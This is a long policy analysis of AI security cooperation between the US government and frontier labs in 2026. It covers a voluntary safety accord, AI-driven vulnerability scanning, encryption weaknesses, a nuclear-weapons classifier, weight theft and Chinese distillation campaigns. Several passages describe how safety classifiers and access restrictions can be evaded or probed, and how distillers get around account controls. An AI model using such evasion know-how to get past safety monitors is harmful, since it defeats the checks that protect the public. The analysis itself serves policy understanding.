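Those three words limit the audit considerably. An auditor can check whether a control is well designed for the danger, or whether it works as the company intended. The accord requires only the second check. Suppose a company decides to screen one in every thousand conversations for signs of weapons work. If it does, its controls are operating as intended, and the auditor can issue a clean report even if the sample is far too small. Ordinary audits of a company's security controls usually cover design as well as operation, so the signatories had a better model available.

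The fourth layer is an independent board committee that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. How much this adds depends on the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors who would oversee him need his consent to keep their seats.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A final paragraph says it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law.

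Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord adds outside audits of controls, the board committee and the promise about hacking. But its four layers omit a good deal of what companies had promised Biden. They don't require companies to publish anything about a model or share findings with the government, and they include nothing specific about protecting weights. Auditors report problems to the board, which the accord doesn't require to disclose them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers, or had promised to.

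Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no stated mechanism for holding a company liable. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceiving consumers, would be the obvious agency to act on a broken promise. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

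### What has happened since the signing

On the day, Trump said he would name someone within days to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The Super Intelligence Force that the White House mentioned in November may be that committee.

Some signatories had started work on common standards before they went to the White House. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led standards body in a July essay. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The day before the signing, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three had decided to model the body on the Financial Industry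 Regulatory Authority, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. That organization's power comes largely from a law that requires brokers to join, and there is no such law for AI companies.

The audits need common standards. In early November, five weeks after the signing, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might judge controls it had helped to design. It might also accept a scope too narrow to cover the worst risks, and customers could then mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of the auditors' own work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, adds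 that rules would protect careful firms from competitors that undercut them.

Both writers sell audits and would profit from rules that favoured established firms, but the accord's text shows that they are right about the gap. The company picks its auditor, pays it and can replace it. American law also lets listed companies pay their financial auditors, but a public board sets the rules for those auditors and inspects them.

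Several signatories have since made more promises. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that by 4 December Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, as well as Microsoft, had accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. They aim at a "human-centred approach" to AI. Showing that the accord is working would still require evidence that the six companies have hired auditors and set up board committees.

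### The argument over the accord

Support for the accord has mostly been lukewarm. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but conceded that it leaves other questions unanswered. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". This is slightly unfair, because under the four layers each company assesses itself and hires someone to check the assessment.

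Trump gave the main practical reason for self-policing when he told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But the British institute's tests of Mythos Preview show that outsiders can test a model if its developer gives them access. The accord requires a company to give access only to the auditor it has hired.

OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the signing because of safety concerns, which suggests that innovation and safety sometimes conflict, though Huang argued that they do not. Supporters can fairly find the same episode somewhat reassuring, since no law required the company to stop.

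The people who signed the accord disagree about what comes next, which makes the claim that it is only a start less convincing. Amodei has called for slower development of frontier models and said that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks, by contrast, treated the matter as finished. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails".

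Perhaps the most damaging objection is that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026). The wording supports this, since "as intended" means as the company intended. The best reply is that the regular meetings could produce a shared standard, which would stop companies from choosing easy ones for themselves, but this depends on six competitors agreeing to make their own audits harder.

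Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Defenders of the accord can answer that no such law was on offer in September 2026. Congress was deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete. Four layers of control are better than none, provided they don't become an excuse for delaying a law.

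The accord might also have unintended legal effects. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer who doubts that self-regulation will solve the problem, told AFP that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside". In an American negligence case, a court may consider an industry's own standards when deciding what counts as reasonable care. OpenAI already faces a class action over its models' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. That intrusion happened before the accord, but the victim of a later one could cite the accord in court, because OpenAI's president promised in it to prevent such intrusions.

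## What security information and access do companies share with government?

The September accord does not require AI companies to tell the government anything, but they were already sharing a good deal with it before the accord. Besides submitting models for testing, they had given defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, reported software flaws, disclosed mathematical discoveries that threaten encryption, and built a safeguard with nuclear weapons experts. A company gains from such exchanges when it needs something only others have, such as the source code of an operating system or knowledge of how a bomb works. But the exchanges also give more people information that could do harm, and some of those people work for agencies that themselves break into computers.

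### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a first group of about 50 trusted partners that build or maintain important software. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* names Apple, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft among them. More than 40 of the partners were less prominent organisations. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

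Anthropic looked for partners whose software many others depend on, because fixing that software protects everyone who uses it. On 2 June it announced places in Project Glasswing for about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked with the US government for several weeks beforehand, and that each new organisation must meet security requirements. Also on 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government a role in choosing such partners.

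A partner runs the model on its own code, and its engineers check the findings, repair the real flaws and send users an update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, meaning those in the top two grades of severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not have done this alone, because it doesn't have most of the partners' code and can't send updates to their users.

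It had more freedom with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, but the repairs still depended on the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers. By 22 May very few of the suspected flaws had got through every stage:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
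| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking them first, because maintainers had asked it to. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon because maintainers had only recently received most of the reports.

Few fixes seem to have followed. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all grades from Anthropic, with just 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws. The 217 can't be the total for the whole project, as *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presented it, because Mozilla alone had fixed more by May. The count also misses repairs that maintainers didn't announce,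 but it is still good evidence that open-source repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. The much larger figure of 129,000 verified flaws in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) probably includes flaws that partners found in their own software.

OpenAI has restricted its models in two ways. In June it limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. In September it planned to release a newer model, Astra, to everyone but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Astra had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. Holding back only some abilities lets ordinary customers use the model for other work, but it relies on safeguards that a clever user may get around. Anthropic has moved in the same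 direction, expanding a scheme in October that gives vetted security teams its models with fewer safeguards.

Every partner adds employees and computers through which an outsider might reach a restricted model. Anthropic admitted in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview, so someone with a stolen login could have done great damage. Too much secrecy can also do harm. Anthropic at first required partners to keep their findings confidential, then reversed this in May. The change matters most to organisations outside the programme that use the same code as a partner and need to know about flaws in it.

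### Checking flaws and deciding what to repair first

One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built an attack that would let a criminal forge security certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. Under Anthropic's usual procedure, its staff or an outside security firm reproduce a flaw, reassess its severity and check for an existing fix. They then send a report to the software's maintainers, who write the fix. Anthropic normally publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, to give users time to update. The wolfSSL flaw had a fix by May, before Anthropic had published its technical analysis.

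This procedure works well for one flaw but badly for thousands. Several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its own findings as duplicates, nearly eight times as many as it had marked as fixed. Other reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. The scanner leaves maintainers to check its reports, which can be a lot of work.

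Even correct reports can arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average, so a maintainer fixing 20 of them one at a time would need about 40 weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Somebody has to decide which flaws are urgent, based on who uses the software and whether criminals are already exploiting the flaw.

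Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary clearinghouse for companies, led by the Treasury. According to the clause quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, the clearinghouse "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", checks the flaws and sets priorities for repair. The White House announced its launch under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the order's 30-day deadline (K&L Gates, 2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with industry partners.

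Gold Eagle seems to be operating. In July the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, a claim that CyberScoop repeated. But the announcement gives no figures for flaws received or repaired. VulnCheck's count shows little sign of faster repairs, at least in open-source software. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes.

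A clearinghouse could still do things that no AI company can. Anthropic can't see OpenAI's list of unpublished flaws, so it can't avoid duplicating OpenAI's work. It also doesn't know which flaws foreign spies are using or which power stations run the affected software, though government agencies may know both.

A central list of unrepaired flaws would be dangerous because it would be extremely valuable to a thief. It would also be valuable to the government's own hackers, and the order has the Treasury consult the NSA. The government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, and it has sometimes kept one for years. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, until someone stole the agency's attack code. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, but the thieves published the code in April, and in May the WannaCry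 attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

A company can reduce this risk by reporting each flaw to the software's maintainer before or when it tells the government. The maintainer can then fix the flaw even if the NSA would prefer otherwise.

### Discoveries that threaten encryption

An update can fix a software flaw, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, every browser, bank and router that uses the method has to switch to another. The switch can take years, and thieves could use a published attack in the meantime.

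Some such discoveries are safe to publish. In July 2026 Anthropic described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Neither affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the administration and the leading AI developers date back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

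On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office publicly announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

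Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods or publish their own methods. They said the weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, and that they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

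The companies needed the government's help because they have no authority over its networks, and a warning from two AI companies about their own models might have looked like advertising. The NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, could also judge how serious the weaknesses were.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News based on two anonymous sources. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The agency was also considering security clearances for people who do sensitive research, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding.

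The NSA disputed the reports of a pause on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), and VandeHei could not confirm that every company had complied. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such decisions. His remark suggests that the government did intervene in some way.

The best argument for a pause is that spies cannot steal a discovery a company has not made. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports giving defenders time before anyone publishes a dangerous discovery, but opposes slowing discovery itself. Experts trust an encryption method because many people have tried to break it and failed, and adversaries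 can find the same weaknesses independently. Shafi Goldwasser of MIT won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their joint statement, which suggests that they were also unhappy with the pause.

The likely timing supports Goldwasser's view. A pause gains time only until someone else makes the same discovery, and one of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong, need until 2027 to replace their own encryption. Most organisations will probably take longer. A pause of a few months would probably end too early to protect those organisations, and defenders would learn nothing about other weaknesses in the meantime.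 A pause of a few weeks while companies improve their defences against spies is easier to justify.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the NSA was already aware of the weaknesses. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, regards who found them first as a key question. An agency that reads foreign communications benefits from a weakness that nobody else knows about, and a right to see findings first would let it learn of each new one before most defenders. No public evidence shows that the NSA hid these particular weaknesses. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected, which an agency that wanted to keep using the weaknesses would not do.

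Partial disclosure also worked badly. According to Soghoian, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses, and that it might not need a quantum computer. If Valsorda is right, attackers could work out from the guidance roughly where to look. Defenders still had no official list of affected methods, and Soghoian worries that they will rush their upgrades and cause outages. He also thinks a ban on research is futile, telling Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

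### A safeguard built with nuclear secrets

Much knowledge of nuclear weapons is secret, so the government has to give the company the important information. Anthropic wanted a classifier, a program that reads conversations with its models and flags any that seem to be about building a nuclear weapon. Most questions about nuclear subjects are innocent, such as a student asking how fission works or a patient asking about radioactive medicines. To separate these from dangerous questions, Anthropic needed to know which details matter to someone building a bomb.

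The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024. It gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that engineers without access to weapons secrets could use it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and then generated several hundred artificial conversations to test it, so it did not have to show the government its customers' real conversations. The agency's experts reviewed the results, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier.

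Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had been right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. It caught about 95% of the dangerous conversations and raised no false alarms about harmless ones. The company was already using it on some of its traffic.

These results are encouraging, but real traffic is a harder test because almost all of it is harmless. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. If ten of the million were dangerous, the classifier would probably catch nine or ten, and reviewers would have to find them among the 10,000 false alarms. Anthropic got false alarms in practice when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. It reduced the problem by having a model review groups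 of flagged conversations together.

Sharing the warning signs is risky because a leaked list would show a weapons programme which details the American government considers important. Someone could also learn a little about the list by asking many similar questions and noting which ones the classifier blocks. Because of the risk of revealing the list, outside researchers can't see it to check whether it is good.

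Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the government. Such classifiers would do little to protect open-weight models, because users could run the models without them.

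## Does security cooperation protect a country's lead in AI?

American officials defend their work with AI companies as a way to stay safe and ahead of China. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In its fact sheet on Executive Order 14409, the White House promised that the public and private sectors would together ensure that the United States "continues to dominate globally".

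The order makes a more modest claim for cooperation. In it, Trump attributes the existing lead to light regulation and the industry's "enormous talent and innovation". He brings in cooperation only afterwards, as a way to secure computer systems and prevent theft.

There is a good case that security cooperation protects a country's lead in AI. A frontier model costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, and a company whose model is copied bears only part of the country's loss, so it has too little reason to pay for the best security. Companies also lack the government's intelligence and legal powers, so those that work with officials are likely to keep their discoveries secret for longer. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a June 2026 letter that copying would help China reach the abilities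 of Mythos Preview sooner.

Supporters say security cooperation prevents the theft of model weights, limits distillation, shows officials how advanced rivals are, gives the country influence over technical standards, and wins customers for tested models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Theft of model weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work for the military, described five levels of security for model weights. At each level, a company should be able to stop a more formidable attacker:

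1. an amateur with a few days and about $1,000;
2. a professional hacker with a few weeks and about $10,000;
3. a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, with up to about $1 million;
4. a leading state's hackers on a routine operation, with about 100 people and $10 million;
5. a leading state's hackers on a top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth security level and would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A state that spends heavily on an attack can tamper with hardware before the company buys it, recruit or blackmail engineers, and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. Intelligence agencies understand these methods best. Companies also lack the legal power to investigate their staff as the government investigates people who handle classified information.

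Companies don't reveal enough about their defences for outsiders to place them on this scale today, partly because a full description would help thieves. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard that aimed to stop most attackers, but not the most capable states. Researchers who scored companies on the 2023 commitments also found that weight security was a weak point. In 2026 intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work on encryption, and the NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause that work. The request is the best clue from that year, though an indirect one, because it suggests that officials didn't trust the companies' defences.

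The argument that companies need state help against state spies is therefore convincing, but no public evidence shows that they have received enough help to prevent a theft. The September accord contains nothing specific about model weights. The order's security conditions apply to the government's own access to a model, which creates another place from which the model could leak. China's shortage of chips may offer some protection, because a thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and their supply limits how many users it can serve.

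### Distillation

A rival that can't steal a model can still distil it by opening accounts under false names, asking the model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. The answers are especially useful when they include step-by-step reasoning. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

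In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (reported in Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

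Anthropic's September figures were much larger (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The figures cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
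| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the one Anthropic gave the senators, and the two periods overlap. Either the campaign grew much larger in the summer or Anthropic missed most of it at first. If Anthropic missed most of it, the true totals for the other developers could be much higher too.

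On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the complaint in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They described a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that let Chinese developers get around American companies' regional restrictions and hide who is sending the requests. If an American company blocks one route, the software switches to another. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

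The advisory is more convincing about how distillation was done than about how much it helped. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the Chinese developers wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 only that August, so GPT-5 could at most have contributed to a later version.

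China's commerce ministry called the American charges "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run *Global Times* that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba did not respond to the newspaper. Tian is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts.

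Defences against distillation seem to work. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, and that the filters blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Those are the company's own early figures, but reporting on the Chinese developer Z.ai gives them some support. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and had not done so. One of them attributed the delay partly to American safeguards. The safeguards haven't stopped Z.ai's progress, though. It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

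The companies did most of this work themselves. Anthropic attributed the campaigns against Claude and built its own safeguards. Cooperation could help companies see all the routes at once. A distiller that spreads its questions over Anthropic, OpenAI and several cloud services may look like an ordinary customer to each of them, so the agencies urged companies to compare what they see. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. Both ideas are sensible, but the evidence so far concerns safeguards rather than information sharing.

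Restricting a new model to trusted partners should also help, since a rival has to query a model to distil it. That protection ends when the model goes on general sale. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Action Plan gave another reason to test American models. Because America leads, the dangers in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, according to a passage of the plan quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. NIST says the plan also directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

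CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models. NIST reported that, in CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, though it was the best Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. The gap between US and Chinese models was still large in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

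In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. It scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI has also reported strengths. In its tests, publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, and CAISI thought the model was probably more resistant to such attacks than other open-weight models.

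Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest one. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American closed model on one index, but was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

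| Source of the estimate | Chinese model or group | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | general ability | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | leading open-weight models | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | hacking | about 4 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | a general index | about 3 months |

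The American lead is probably between three and eight months. The two institutes work together and use the same testing software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers would be, but the private index gives a similar estimate. The British institute's July estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. All the estimates cover only announced models. Chinese companies may have better ones in private, as American companies do, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

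The argument for letting officials test models before release has held up well. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot had a model with comparable hacking ability by October and published its weights in November. Officials who tested the American model before its release would have had more than four months to prepare before anyone could download a comparable one.

An accurate estimate of the lead is useful. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was only two months behind, and officials who believed that might have thought even 30 days of testing too risky. Cooperation clearly helps here, because CAISI needs American developers' consent to test their models properly. Of all the claims for cooperation, this one has the best evidence. But an accurate estimate helps preserve the lead only if officials act on it.

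### Standards and customers

According to the Action Plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". That is an argument for a large industry rather than for security cooperation, and recent experience doesn't fully support it. CAISI uses software from the British institute to run its tests, though Britain's AI industry is far smaller than America's. The European Union wrote the code of practice that American developers can use to show compliance with its AI Act. In September 2026, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing, and the United States did not join them.

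A respected American testing centre could plausibly have more influence than a large industry alone, because engineers elsewhere tend to copy methods that work. They might adopt CAISI's published method for combining benchmarks, for example. But CAISI keeps most of its work on American models private, and engineers can't copy methods they haven't seen.

The same secrecy weakens the claim about customers. A government test can't reassure a bank in Brazil unless the bank knows the result. Price and ability clearly matter to buyers, and Chinese developers compete well on price. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. It also reports that the company's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, so investors evidently didn't think weaker safeguards would ruin the business.

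Z.ai might have grown even faster with better safeguards, so its success doesn't prove that testing has no commercial value. The American government can also tell its own agencies to buy tested models. But the claim that testing attracts customers around the world is still a guess.

### What else explains the lead?

Computing power best explains the American lead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the cooling equipment could remove and, from that, how much power the computers could use. They then used figures for Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

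Cottier and Bye estimated that the Chinese data centre at Horinger has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. The Horinger estimate is rough, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even at the top of that range Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

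The gap in chip production is even wider. Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's 910C has about three quarters of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have two and a half times as much as the H100. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much by 2028.

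American export controls cause much of this shortage. Chinese developers get around them partly by using Nvidia chips in other countries, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for much of that use. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and people familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Looser controls could quickly help China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

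These controls have the strongest claim of any measure to protecting America's lead. Because they are binding rules, they depend little on voluntary cooperation, even if companies' test results help officials decide how strict to make them.

Chinese models are only months behind despite a 25-fold gap in chip production, so computing power can't be the whole explanation. Rented Nvidia chips partly explain why the models are so close. Distillation may explain more, since it gives a developer abilities that an American company has already used its computing power to create. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that distillation could therefore undercut the chip controls. If so, defences against distillation are valuable beyond their direct effect, because they also make the chip controls more effective.

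An advantage in money is hard to separate from an advantage in chips, because AI companies spend so much on chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, about 60 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. American developers' easier access to capital is surely an advantage, but even with unlimited money, a Chinese company could not legally buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

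Trump put talent first in his order, but the United States doesn't lead in simple counts of researchers. EconoTimes reports that in a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States. These counts don't measure ability, so most of the very best researchers may still be in the United States.

China's advantage is energy. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a huge expansion of its power supply that could help it narrow the gap with America. But electricity is of limited use to an AI developer that can't get enough good chips, and China still has less data-centre capacity than America. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put American capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China's at just over 24.

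### Why nobody has measured the effect of cooperation

A study of cooperation's effect would need a comparison, but all the leading American developers cooperate with the government in some way. Comparing them with Chinese companies wouldn't isolate the effect of cooperation, because the two groups also differ in chips, money and much else. Comparing America before and after the agreements has a similar problem, because the government tightened its chip controls and companies improved their safeguards during the same period.

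The British institute's estimate of the gap in hacking fell from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, even as the US government signed more agreements with developers. But the gap might have narrowed faster without those agreements. Some of the most important successes would also go unreported, because intelligence agencies rarely announce that they have stopped a theft.

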